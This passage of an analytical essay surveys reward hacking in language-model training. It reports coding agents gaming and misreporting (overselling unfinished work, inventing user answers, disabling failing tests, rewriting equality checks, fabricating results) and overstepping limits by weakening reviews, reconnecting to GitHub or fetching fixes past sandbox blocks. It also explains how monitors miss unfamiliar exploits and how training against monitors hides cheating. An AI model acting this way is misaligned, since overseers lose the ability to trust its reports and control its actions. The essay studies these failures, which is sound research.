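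Users who see agents doing real work sometimes notice problems that no score would reveal. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the AI research organization Transluce, describes a coding agent that was supposed to ask its user a series of questions and record the answers. The tool for asking was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent treated each one as a choice the user had made, then saved a document full of invented decisions. The problem was noticed when the confused user asked why there had been no questions.

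Instead of relying on complaints, Transluce collected 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and its own work, and had Claude Opus 5 judge each transcript against detailed written criteria. The study covered two behaviors: overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a check on its work without permission. Of the public sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. Not all of this behavior is specification gaming, but disabling a failing test so that a change can go through comes very close.

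These rates are probably underestimates, because Transluce designed the criteria mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases and told the judge to treat cases of doubtful severity as not severe. Omissions were especially hard to catch, because the judge had to check the entire transcript to confirm that something was missing. For similar reasons, Transluce decided not to measure laziness.

Users' reactions were hard to interpret. Some sessions ended early, and some users withdrew their complaints. One user kept giving work to an agent that had repeatedly overridden the project's protections, perhaps because skipping the usual process was convenient. A record built from complaints would leave out cases like that.

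The sessions also differed in what an agent had the chance to do. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review, which gave agents a review to evade.

Even when the developer has the logs, discovery can take months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models submitting real forms and working around access restrictions during tests and internal work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives dates for one case, provided by the police department that received the form. Claude submitted it on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, so no public list from August could have included the case, whatever the company's policy on publishing. The model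 doesn't seem to have been gaming a score, but an exploit could go unnoticed in the same logs for just as long.

### Exploits that nobody has described yet

Written instructions or labeled examples define what a monitor treats as cheating, and people usually base both on cases they have already found. Poolside builds its judges around exploits it has identified, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this approach catches only known forms of reward hacking.

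The bias can reinforce itself. Suppose reviewers find ten cases of test tampering and no reward loops. They write instructions that describe test tampering, and the monitor finds more of it. Those cases go into a dataset used to train the next monitor. Reward loops could be happening all along and be missed because no monitor has been given an example of one.

Quan and colleagues tested how well training carries over to unfamiliar material. They trained a small model on all but one of their six sources, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each source. AUROC improved on five of the six, and the average rose from 0.859 to 0.895. On the remaining source, a collection of short tasks called School of Reward Hacks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Training on known exploits often helps with new material, but it can make a monitor worse. Performance fell further when the format changed.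 A monitor trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.492 on open-ended transcripts, which is about chance, although the untrained model had scored 0.783.

Monitors trained only on successful exploits can also miss failed attempts. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding runs in which the model could edit the tests. Monitors trained to recognize successful exploits detected them with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987, but scored only 0.133 to 0.650 on all attempted shortcuts, whether or not they had worked. A score below 0.5 means that a monitor tended to rate honest runs as more suspicious than attempted cheating. Monitors trained on attempts scored 0.962 to 0.998. The difference arose because the success-based labels counted failed attempts to cheat as clean examples.

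Some monitors are broader. METR's instructions for HCAST covered any unintended way of getting a high score, which would include a reward loop. If loops had been common in those runs, the monitor would have had a fair chance of flagging some. But every score was capped at 1, so a model had little to gain from a loop, and HCAST is therefore a weak test of whether models would use one.

Developers can make detection harder by training against a monitor. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. After such training, a lack of alerts is poor evidence that the cheating has stopped. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws and then fixing the scoring function, without penalizing the model.

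Before training *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi had an agent attack the coding environments in search of leaked solutions and other weaknesses. The agent was given examples of exploits from earlier experiments, and it tried those while looking for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi had never observed in training and that its cleanup had not covered. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, which found more, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any of the environments.

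This is the best evidence here that exploits seen in training can be a small part of what is available. However, a model in training might never try some of the exploits that a dedicated attacker finds. The agent's eventual failure also doesn't show that the environments were safe. Xiaomi continued to audit runs during training because the model might discover shortcuts that the search had missed.

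Those audits kept finding some cheating, but the confirmed share stayed below 2% throughout training. To count toward that figure, a case appears to have needed evidence that the model had relied on an outside or leaked answer. Xiaomi also ran separate audits that looked at code more as a project's maintainers would. In models trained without Xiaomi's more detailed grading, these audits found looser validation, configuration changes made just for the evaluation, and code that silently ignored errors. All of these could help a program pass its tests without a leaked answer.

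## What developers disclose about training

The public does not automatically learn about exploits that developers find in their own training logs. In classical work, a person who noticed an exploit could usually report it by telling a colleague or filling in a form. The people who notice exploits in language-model training mostly work for companies, which own the logs, the tasks and the scoring code. Several companies, most of them Chinese, nonetheless published accounts of such exploits in 2026. Nearly all are about coding agents that looked up the fix for a bug instead of working it out.

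### Why an exploit may stay private

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason. Anyone can follow the story of the boat because CoastRunners was a published game. To explain an exploit in a private training environment, a developer has to reveal something about the task, the tests and the reward, all of which interest rivals. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an open coding agent at Renmin University of China and the company BOSS Zhipin. In *SWE-Master*, they complain that many leading systems are closed, which hides how developers build training data and optimize their models.

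Public environments are much easier to write about. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained with reinforcement learning, names several that leaked answers. SWE-rebench V2 included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, SWE-Gym left the real fix in the project's git history, and Xiaomi's MiMo coding environment kept reference solutions on a branch inside the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works.

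Embarrassment may also affect what developers disclose, since an exploit casts doubt on a model's scores. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains that the official task files for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, still contained the correct solutions. This could inflate evaluation scores as well as corrupt training. The report illustrates the problem with a graph of cheating attempts by Qwen3-32B, a model from Xiaomi's competitor Alibaba. It says Xiaomi repeatedly confirmed that there was no reward hacking in its own model. Nine months later, *MiMo-V2.6* acknowledged that early experiments had shown a tendency toward reward hacking in MiMo. The reports cover different models, so they don't contradict each other, and it is only a guess that embarrassment influenced the first.

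Often a developer just fixes the problem and moves on. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an exploit that appeared when the researchers used the benchmark's checker as a training reward. In search tasks that called for a single write action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged the result, which then accepted wrong answers. The researchers solved the problem by adding a check on style. The case is public because they chose to describe it in a paragraph of an appendix.

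Other reports describe fixes but reveal less about the hacks themselves. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that its developers wrote blocking rules based on hacking they had observed, and excluded confirmed cases from training. The rules stop agents from retrieving existing solutions, upstream code or hidden test materials, so a reader can guess roughly what the agents had been doing. The section on reward hacking in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaned repositories, separate grading environments and a model that checked passing solutions for signs of hacking, but gives no example of a hack.

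The two best-known reporting laws would not change this in ordinary cases. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by consequences such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An agent that copies a bug fix during training causes none of these.

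California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes a little closer. Most of the incidents it covers also involve injury, death or catastrophic harm, but one category is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An extreme training exploit could meet that definition, but the developer would report it to a state office, and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests.

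### A filter with published terms

Outsiders rarely learn what a company has held back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is useful here because METR published the terms of its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, it wrote the public report.

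The companies had no right to approve that public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, and could redact or anonymize non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

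METR acknowledges that its own choices also affected what was reported. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also says they removed a number of "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and the report doesn't mark every place where these were cut. Although a risk assessment can do without such details, a catalog of exploits consists almost entirely of them, so the redactions could still be a large loss for anyone compiling one.

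The purpose of the assessment narrows the selection further. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents in the assessment came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating on METR's own tasks. A chart rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and how much it did to avoid detection. An agent that kept collecting the same reward might score close to zero on both scales. Someone choosing incidents for the chart would have little reason to include such a case, even if no company objected.

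Under the terms, an outside evaluator can learn of a case, consider it interesting and still not publish it. None of this is evidence that a company hid a reward loop.

### What the open reports describe

The most detailed accounts of training exploits come from technical reports on models and training software. Most of these accounts concern repository repair. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build such tasks by taking a real bug from a public software project and giving the agent a copy of the code from before the fix. They reward the agent for passing hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If the copy also contains the project's later history, as it did at Poolside, the agent can look up the fix.

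Xiaomi measured attempts to cheat by reading a project's history by counting commands such as "git log --all" in the runs of Qwen3-32B. Song and colleagues disabled two commands that display this history, and their training environment returned a warning when the agent tried either one. They present this as a precaution, so it is little evidence of how often their agent would have cheated.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes deleting the branches, tags and links to online copies that could expose a later fix. In later stages of training, agents still tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history again. The team believed that nobody had reported this behavior before. Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team left it on but blocked any command that combined a repository link with a networking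 tool, and told the agent why. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that it had effectively eliminated the cheating.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, list four routes to the reference code in *Agent Lightning v1.0*. Their agent read the git history, downloaded source code with ordinary web tools, installed packages that contained the source, and wrote Python code to fetch it. They found several of these examples by having AI agents review training logs. The package route matters for Alibaba's rule, because a command that installs a package by name needn't contain a repository link. The rule as described would let it through. (Alibaba's agents may never have tried it, of course.)

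*The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates leaks that developers leave in the environment from shortcuts that agents find for themselves. Developers can remove the leaks before training starts, but they can't fully prevent the shortcuts by cleaning the starting files, because the shortcuts depend on how the agent searches for information.

The most informative numbers come from *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It reports that agents recovered target code from build folders, spare copies of the source and package caches. In one early training run on CodeWorld, agents did this in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of attempts that earned a positive reward. CodeWorld is a set of tasks that ask the agent to add a feature to existing software.

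These two figures are enough to work out how well the exploit paid. Let *E* mean that an attempt used the exploit and *R* that it earned a reward. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*R* | *E*) / *P*(*R*) = *P*(*E* | *R*) / *P*(*E*) = 42.84 / 12.33 ≈ 3.47.

For attempts without the exploit, the corresponding ratio is (100 − 42.84) / (100 − 12.33) ≈ 0.65. Attempts that used the exploit therefore earned a reward about 5.3 times as often as those that didn't. The tasks with leaks may also have been easier, which could explain part of that gap. Still, more than two fifths of the successes that training could reinforce involved copied code.

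Honest success on CodeWorld was also hard to achieve. Zhang and colleagues screened 3,122 new tasks with another model, which failed all eight attempts on 2,566 of them.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from work led by Huawei, gives incidence rates for three exploits. Agents read the git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. Du and colleagues state that they measured these rates before deploying their defenses, but they don't define a case. Agent runs would be the natural denominator, but it could also be runs that reached grading, or runs that passed.

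Du and colleagues also don't explain the ranges. They trained the same base model with three different coding tools, so each range may run from the lowest of the three results to the highest, but that is a guess. A fourth rate in the list, 2.5%, is for graders that mistakenly applied the reference fix themselves. Elsewhere they give this rate as a share of inspected tasks, so the list probably mixes units.

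Depending on the denominator, the same behavior in Zhang and colleagues' run could reasonably be reported as 12% or 43%, so comparing the 20.5% from *LEGO-RL* with either figure would be a mistake. Honest programmers also read history and edit tests, and Du and colleagues don't report what share of these cases led to an undeserved reward.

The following table orders the reports roughly from the most detailed to the least.

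| Report | Exploits described | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Huawei and Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Copying target code from git history, build folders and package caches | Share of all attempts and of rewarded attempts in one run |
| Du and colleagues (Huawei) | Reading git history, editing tests, downloading the fix | Rates with no stated denominator |
| *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi) | Using leaked or published fixes | A table of representative cases |
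| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi) | Reading git history | Keyword counts for a competitor's model |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Alibaba) | Reconnecting to GitHub, downloading project history | Specific commands, no incidence rate |
| He and colleagues (Microsoft) | Four ways of obtaining reference code | A list, no rates |
| *Avalon-M1* | Hidden test names in feedback, leaked reference solutions | Named environments and a count of fixes |
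| *Gaia2* | Overwhelming a model that judges answers | One worked example |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Retrieving fixes, changing tests, overfitting to visible tests | Types of behavior |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Retrieving solutions, upstream code or test materials | Types of behavior that the rules block |
| Song and colleagues (Renmin University and BOSS Zhipin) | Reading git history | A precaution |
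| *Beam Model Technical Report* | None named | Defenses only |

*Avalon-M1* reports that its developers made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. This is not a count of exploitable tasks, because it includes fixes to broken ones. In one public collection, for example, 982 tasks needed programs that were missing.

### Why coding agents dominate

Apart from *Gaia2*, every report in the table that names an exploit takes its examples from software work. The reports aren't a random sample, but the imbalance is large enough to matter when interpreting a list of known exploits. Most of the exploits these reports add to the list are new ways to find an existing answer. Because developers have mostly described one kind of task, the list could give readers the impression that language models favor this kind of exploit.

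He et al., for example, trained agents for web search, general computer tasks and coding, but list exploits only for the coding agent. They say they focused on it because there are few reproducible examples of training coding agents. The other two agents may have had nothing to exploit, or the researchers may have looked at them less closely.

Coding exploits are also more useful to publish. Many developers train on the same public collections of software bugs, so a warning about leaked history helps all of them. Several reports can also describe the same leak for this reason. Publishing an exploit of a company's private reward for, say, office work would help fewer outsiders and reveal more about the company's methods. These incentives would filter out some patterns more than others, unlike general secrecy. This is an inference from what the reports contain, since developers don't explain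 what they left out.

Reward loops fit these reports particularly poorly. In Du and colleagues' training, each attempt receives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so repeating a step earns nothing extra. On a fixed set of 500 test tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget repeating a pattern without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4% over training. Du and colleagues correctly report this repetition, which earned no reward, as a failure. Song and colleagues similarly describe agents that received no reward because they kept writing and changing tests without submitting an answer.

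These are loops in the everyday sense, and the researchers published them without apparent reluctance. However, they aren't specification gaming, and we can't infer from them what an agent would do if every lap earned reward.

Zhang and colleagues' office tasks were closer to the classical setting because they gave partial credit. A task score of at least 0.7 earned the full reward of 1, while a lower score earned a reward equal to the score. A model acting as grader penalized invalid tool use too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. Zhang and colleagues discuss this separately from reward hacking and don't describe the agent as exploiting the grader, but the problem shows that faulty rewards also affect training outside software repair.

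### System cards and research papers

The leading American labs publish less about individual training runs. Their main public account of a new model is its system card, a safety report that accompanies the release. Three cards from 2025 show the difference between describing how a model was trained and testing the finished model.

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the model tended to write code that returned the exact values a test expected, usually after genuine attempts to solve the problem had failed. Sometimes the model changed the tests instead. Anthropic traced this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but it didn't identify the training environments that produced it.

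Three months later, the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that hard-coding had fallen by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures come from evaluations of the finished models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 likewise reports how often the model was deceptive when a task was impossible or a tool was broken. It also gives a rate for deceptive reasoning in real ChatGPT conversations, 2.1% compared with 4.8% for o3. Outsiders cannot tell from either card's figures which exploits earned rewards during training.

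System cards can also describe individual incidents, and METR used some of these in its assessment. But an incident involving a finished model, like any other evaluation result, is weak evidence about what the model's training rewarded.

OpenAI disclosed a clearer training case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which describes a model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat on unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's parts) during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. As training went on, this model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so. The paper used the reward-hacking model to study how bad behavior spreads. Similarly, surprising results in digital evolution became publishable when they taught researchers something about biology. An exploit that didn't bear on a research question would have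 been harder to publish.

### Whether developers publish more than before

A developer could fairly call this account ungenerous. Classical researchers published few of their failures at the time, and the lists of classical cases include no rates. Companies now describe exploits from recent training runs, name the commands their agents used, and sometimes give percentages. They publish some of this even when it makes their models or training environments look bad.

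This is probably right as a claim about how much developers publish. The rates in *MACO-RL* are more informative about training than anything in the classical lists, although they cover only one run.

The comparison between the two records depends on what share of exploits becomes public, and on whether that share is similar for different patterns. Language-model training involves far more runs, on a much wider range of tasks, than the experiments behind the classical lists. A company can publish ten exploits where a university group published one and still disclose a much smaller fraction of its exploits. The ten may also be variants of a single pattern, such as downloading a bug fix.

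The classical record also benefited from unpublished stories, which Lehman and colleagues could collect by asking for them. A similar request to staff at AI companies would probably run into confidentiality agreements, even if the staff were happy to share their stories.

To show whether the classical patterns have disappeared, developers would need to report how many runs they reviewed for each type of training task, what they rewarded, and what they found, including when they found nothing. More detail about coding exploits wouldn't be enough to show this.

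## How naming and counting create gaps

Even if developers published every exploit they found, anyone comparing the two records would have to decide what counts as one exploit and when two exploits are the same. These decisions can make records of identical behavior look different, or hide a real difference.

People who catalog software security flaws have struggled with naming and counting them for at least twenty years. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) distinguish four biases in the databases they helped to run. Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine, and publication bias from how much of their work they release. Abstraction bias comes from how databases split or merge flaws, since one database may give ten flaws ten identifiers while another gives them a single one. Measurement bias comes from mistakes in analyzing or verifying a flaw. Christey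 and Martin consider abstraction the most common source of trouble for people who compute statistics from these databases, because few of those people know about it.

### What one entry counts

Krakovna's spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, usually has one row per story, but stories vary in how much they cover. A single row covers a hide-and-seek experiment in which the players found four exploits, including surfing on boxes and removing ramps from the play area. Counting exploits would turn that row into four. Three other rows come from one paper on Atari games, where a learned reward model rewarded agents for actions that only looked like success. Those rows would merge into one if the spreadsheet counted faults.

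Christey (2006), in *Open Letter on the Interpretation of "Vulnerability Statistics"*, describes the same difference between two security databases. When one kind of flaw affected several programs in a product, OSVDB created a record for each program, while CVE, which Christey edited, combined them into one. He estimated that OSVDB would have about 50% more records than CVE for the same underlying flaws.

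Researchers who study language models more often report rates, but the rates measure different things. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that also offered shortcuts and found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of each model's runs. One run could fall into several of Thaman's six categories, so summing the categories could count it more than once.

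*Coding or Cheating?* lists each pattern that appeared in at least one of a model's three runs on a task. If an exploit occurs independently in 10% of runs, it will appear in about 27% of groups of three (1 − 0.9³). NIST, the US standards agency, counted individual instances on a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. It identified three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 did, but the number of attempts varied by model, so these counts don't show which model does it more often.

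In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in procedure changed what the numbers measured. The same caution applies to turning rates into catalog entries. A cataloger could reasonably enter the *BAITBENCH* result as one row, as three rows for its three families of shortcut, or as one row per run, so the record could contain many cases but few patterns. *BAITBENCH* was designed to measure how readily agents take shortcuts and doesn't claim to cover every kind, so a pattern may be missing from its results because nobody planted it.

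### What counts as gaming

Krakovna looked for behavior that was clearly a hack, so she would probably have rejected some of the cases that METR counted, in which o3 wrote code to read answers that did not exist. METR, in turn, left out a task called Restricted MLM, which allowed only a small set of operations in a programming library. Models often used forbidden operations and scored very well, but METR could not tell whether they had learned to break the rule for reward or had just forgotten it.

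Researchers disagree more about whether looking up an answer counts as reward hacking. Jain says that retrieving a published fix does, though he accepts that broad access to the web and the code's history may be part of the task on some benchmarks. Adams and colleagues had a harder case, in which the agent drew on a similar graphics program without copying it. They argue that finding a related, solved problem is an important engineering skill, and that such a search can't be dismissed outright as cheating.

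Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash counted uses of "git log --all", which shows a project's full history, as attempts to cheat, but *Coding or Cheating?* treats the same command as ordinary engineering, even when it happens to reveal later changes. *Coding or Cheating?* also accepts a fix that the model remembers from its training data, but counts retrieving the same fix from hidden storage as cheating, although the finished code could be identical.

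Automated judges are another source of disagreement. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repair faults in running software systems, then asked language models to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. They counted a run as an attempt if it scored at least 0.3 and as an exploit if it scored at least 0.85. They counted an exploit as successful if the run also passed the benchmark's checks.

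Four judges scored the same 2,272 runs:

| Judge | Any flag | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Changing the judge from Opus 5 to Astra more than quadruples the rate at which the same runs are flagged. It also raises the exploit count in one record from essentially zero to about 70. Opus 5.5 and Astra ranked the runs in a similar order of suspicion, with a correlation of 0.854, but they disagreed about where gaming begins and put only 51% of runs in the same category. Fu and colleagues caution that these results don't show which judge is most accurate.

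### Failed attempts and written plans

The choice to include or exclude failed attempts can matter more than any of these rules. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long software tasks. On 15 of them, at least one run included a reward-hacking attempt, and on 10, at least one run reached the more serious exploit level. No exploit earned any reward. A catalog of attempts could therefore include three quarters of the tasks, while a catalog of successes would include none.

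The distinction is easy to lose in retelling. In a passage about checks that accept wrong answers, Fu and colleagues summarize *SWE-Marathon* as finding "a verifier bypass in 10.2% of rollouts". Most readers would take this to mean that a tenth of the runs got past the checker.

Classical agents' failed attempts at specification gaming rarely look like attempts. If the CoastRunners boat had entered the lagoon and missed the targets, people would have seen bad driving. If an evolved program had tried to delete the answer file but used the wrong filename, it would have looked like any other unfit program.

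Language models often write down what they are trying to do. METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast graphics program followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no in all ten trials. *BAITBENCH* reports that agents often submitted exploits they recognized as invalid. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up the results of a machine-learning project and submitted an empty model file. Its reasoning described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

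Naming and counting also create gaps in the classical record. Knowingly breaking the user's intent, or searching for hidden answers and finding none, is a recognizable pattern in language models but almost invisible in the classical record. Part of this difference is probably real. METR points out that the boat's agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was cheating. But classical agents left no written plans, so a catalog of their behavior could hardly have shown intent even if they had it.

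The spreadsheet uses words of intent anyway. In its entry for the robot hand, the hand "pretends" to grasp the object "to trick the human evaluator". Training rewarded whatever looked right to the evaluators, which is enough to explain the behavior without any pretending.

A language model's statements are also uncertain evidence of its intent. On some of METR's tasks, o3 consistently claimed that its exploits were what the user wanted. If intent were part of the definition of a pattern, two runs with the same exploit could be categorized differently because one model admitted to cheating and the other didn't. It is better to record stated intent separately and compare the exploits themselves.

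### How the description changes the answer

A pattern can be missing under one description and common under another, as the boat race shows:

| Description | Classical spreadsheet | Language-model record |
|---|---|---|
| Circles to collect the same targets | One row, the boat | None |
| Collects an intermediate reward repeatedly | About seven rows | GPT-5-mini in a text version of the boat race |
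| Maximizes a proxy | Nearly all 62 rows | Nearly every case |

Under the narrowest description, a boat going in circles, a search will almost certainly find no language-model examples, because few language models steer boats. Even GPT-5-mini's behavior in a small boat-race world doesn't count, because it stepped back and forth between two squares instead of circling.

The middle description includes the bicycle, soccer and Elevator Action loops and the pinball player's repeated use of one switch. It also includes a Q\*bert agent that repeatedly lured an opponent off a cliff for an extra life, and an agent that stayed in the treasure room of *Montezuma's Revenge* to collect unlimited points. The pattern has now also been found in a language model, GPT-5-mini, though in an experiment that gave the model a classical task.

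The broadest category, "maximizes a proxy", includes the boat, an edited test and a chatbot that flatters its user. Counting at this level shows no gap between classical and language-model gaming, even if a particular kind of gaming has disappeared.

Published taxonomies can have the same effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts both test rewriting and camera-angle hacks in one "environment-level" class. Because language models often rewrite tests, anyone who compared the records by these classes would conclude that the models still do what the robot hand did.

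### A rule for matching cases

A useful rule counts two cases as the same pattern if the objective has the same flaw and the system exploits it in the same way, even if the cases look completely different. This rule matches a boat-racing agent with a bicycle-riding agent, but not with a language model that edits a test.

For reward loops, the flaw has a fairly exact definition. Suppose a series of moves takes the system through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and back to where it started, so that *s*ₙ = *s*₀. The objective has the flaw if the rewards along the way add up to more than zero:

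*r*(*s*₀, *s*₁) + *r*(*s*₁, *s*₂) + … + *r*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ) > 0.

The sum is positive for the boat, whose targets reappear, and for the bicycle, which was not penalized for moving away from its goal. This ignores the race clock, which never returns to an earlier state. Both agents gained reward by repeating the loop instead of finishing.

Suppose an office agent earns credit for every support ticket it closes, and learns to keep reopening and closing the same one. This would match the boat's behavior. The repetition in Huawei's training would not match, because it was unrewarded. A chatbot that writes long answers because its reward model scores them higher wouldn't match either, since adding a paragraph doesn't return it to an earlier state.

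Test tampering appears in both eras. In one METR example, o3 replaced the equality check so that every comparison came out true. The evolved program that deleted the answer files had done something very similar. In both cases, the system could alter the comparison used to grade it, and it gained by doing so instead of improving its answer.

The rule also separates the robot hand from test rewriting. The hand exploited the camera's partial view of the scene and did not alter the judge. A closer match to the hand would be a language model that arranges its report so that a judge overlooks an error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* puts concealed errors in its "evaluator-level" class and camera-angle hacks in a different one.

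The AI Incident Database offers a precedent for this kind of rule. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. This lets editors group, for example, repeated mistakes by one facial recognition system instead of investigating each as a new incident. A comparison of the two eras has to drop the same-system requirement, but it can keep the emphasis on causes.

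McGregor and colleagues also distinguish incidents, in which harm or near harm allegedly happened, from issues, in which harm has yet to occur or be detected. Catalogs of specification gaming need a similar distinction. *SWE-Marathon* cites a study that found exploitable checkers in more than 15% of the tasks in five benchmarks. Those tasks are opportunities for gaming, and they become cases of gaming only when a model exploits the checker.

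The matching rule works only when a source explains the flaw and how the system benefited from it. Many entries are too short to do this, and a rate alone gives neither detail. People will also disagree about what counts as the same flaw. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a bug kept the agent in the treasure room when the game should have moved it to the next level. A strict reader might call that a software fault and remove it from the seven loops, while a lenient reader would keep it because staying in the room gave unlimited reward. Two people should therefore classify the cases independently and publish their disagreements. Reward loops are well represented in the classical record whether there are six or seven, but for a pattern with only one or two entries, a single disagreement could decide whether the classical record contains a pattern that language models could lack.

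## How much an absence can prove

The case for a real difference between the records is that language models must rarely farm a repeating reward, because the catalogs contain few or no examples of them doing it. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, point out that logic textbooks have treated arguments of this kind as a fallacy since John Locke, although scientists draw conclusions from negative results all the time. Their experiments support a Bayesian resolution. In Bayesian terms, a lack of reports is evidence that something doesn't happen to the extent that somebody would have reported it if it did. We can put rough numbers on this for catalogs of exploits.

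### The chance of an empty record

Let *N* be the number of times a pattern has actually occurred in language models, and *q* the probability that any one occurrence reaches a catalog. This is the product of the shares for the last four links in the chain from event to catalog entry: trace, notice, disclosure and listing. A single occurrence fails to reach a catalog with probability 1 − *q*. If the occurrences are independent, all of them fail with probability

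*P*(no entry) = (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

Nobody has measured these shares for any pattern, so the values here are invented. Suppose 90% of occurrences leave a trace, people notice 30% of those, companies disclose 20% of what people notice, and catalogs include half of what companies disclose. Then *q* = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.027. If the behavior occurred twenty times, the probability that the catalogs would still have no entry for it is 0.973²⁰, or about 58%.

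How far should an empty catalog move somebody who was undecided? Let π be the probability that this person gave, before looking, to the pattern having occurred *N* times, with the remaining 1 − π on its never having occurred. If it never occurred, the catalog is certain to have no entry (ignoring legends like the tank story). Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(occurred | no entry) = π(1 − *q*)ᴺ / [π(1 − *q*)ᴺ + 1 − π].

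With π = 0.5 and the values above, the answer is 0.58 / 1.58, or about 37%. The empty catalog therefore lowers this person's estimate only modestly from 50%.

Suppose instead that people notice 90% of the traces and companies disclose half of what people notice. That raises *q* to about 0.2. Twenty occurrences would then leave no entry only about 1% of the time, and the even prior would fall to about 1%. The catalog looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from its emptiness which one we are in.

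The prior also matters. Someone who started 90% sure that the pattern occurs would end up 84% sure with the lower *q* and 9% sure with the higher one.

The formula also needs a value for *N*, the number of times the pattern occurred, which the word "absent" leaves unclear. With *q* = 0.027, if the pattern occurred three times, an empty catalog would lower the even prior only to 48%. It would take about 110 occurrences for the chance of an empty catalog to fall to one in twenty. An absence can therefore be stronger evidence against a pattern being common than against it existing at all. Even 110 occurrences would be few relative to the scale of training, since a single step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning produces some 25,000 runs.

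*q* also varies by pattern. If monitors built around test tampering detect only 3% of reward loops instead of 30%, *q* for loops drops to 0.0027. Twenty loops would then have a 95% chance of producing no entry, however many reports of tampering there were.

### When the cases share a company

A company's policy on what staff may publish covers every exploit they find, so the cases tend to be published or withheld together. The assumption so far, that each occurrence has its own separate chance of becoming public, is therefore a poor description of how companies work.

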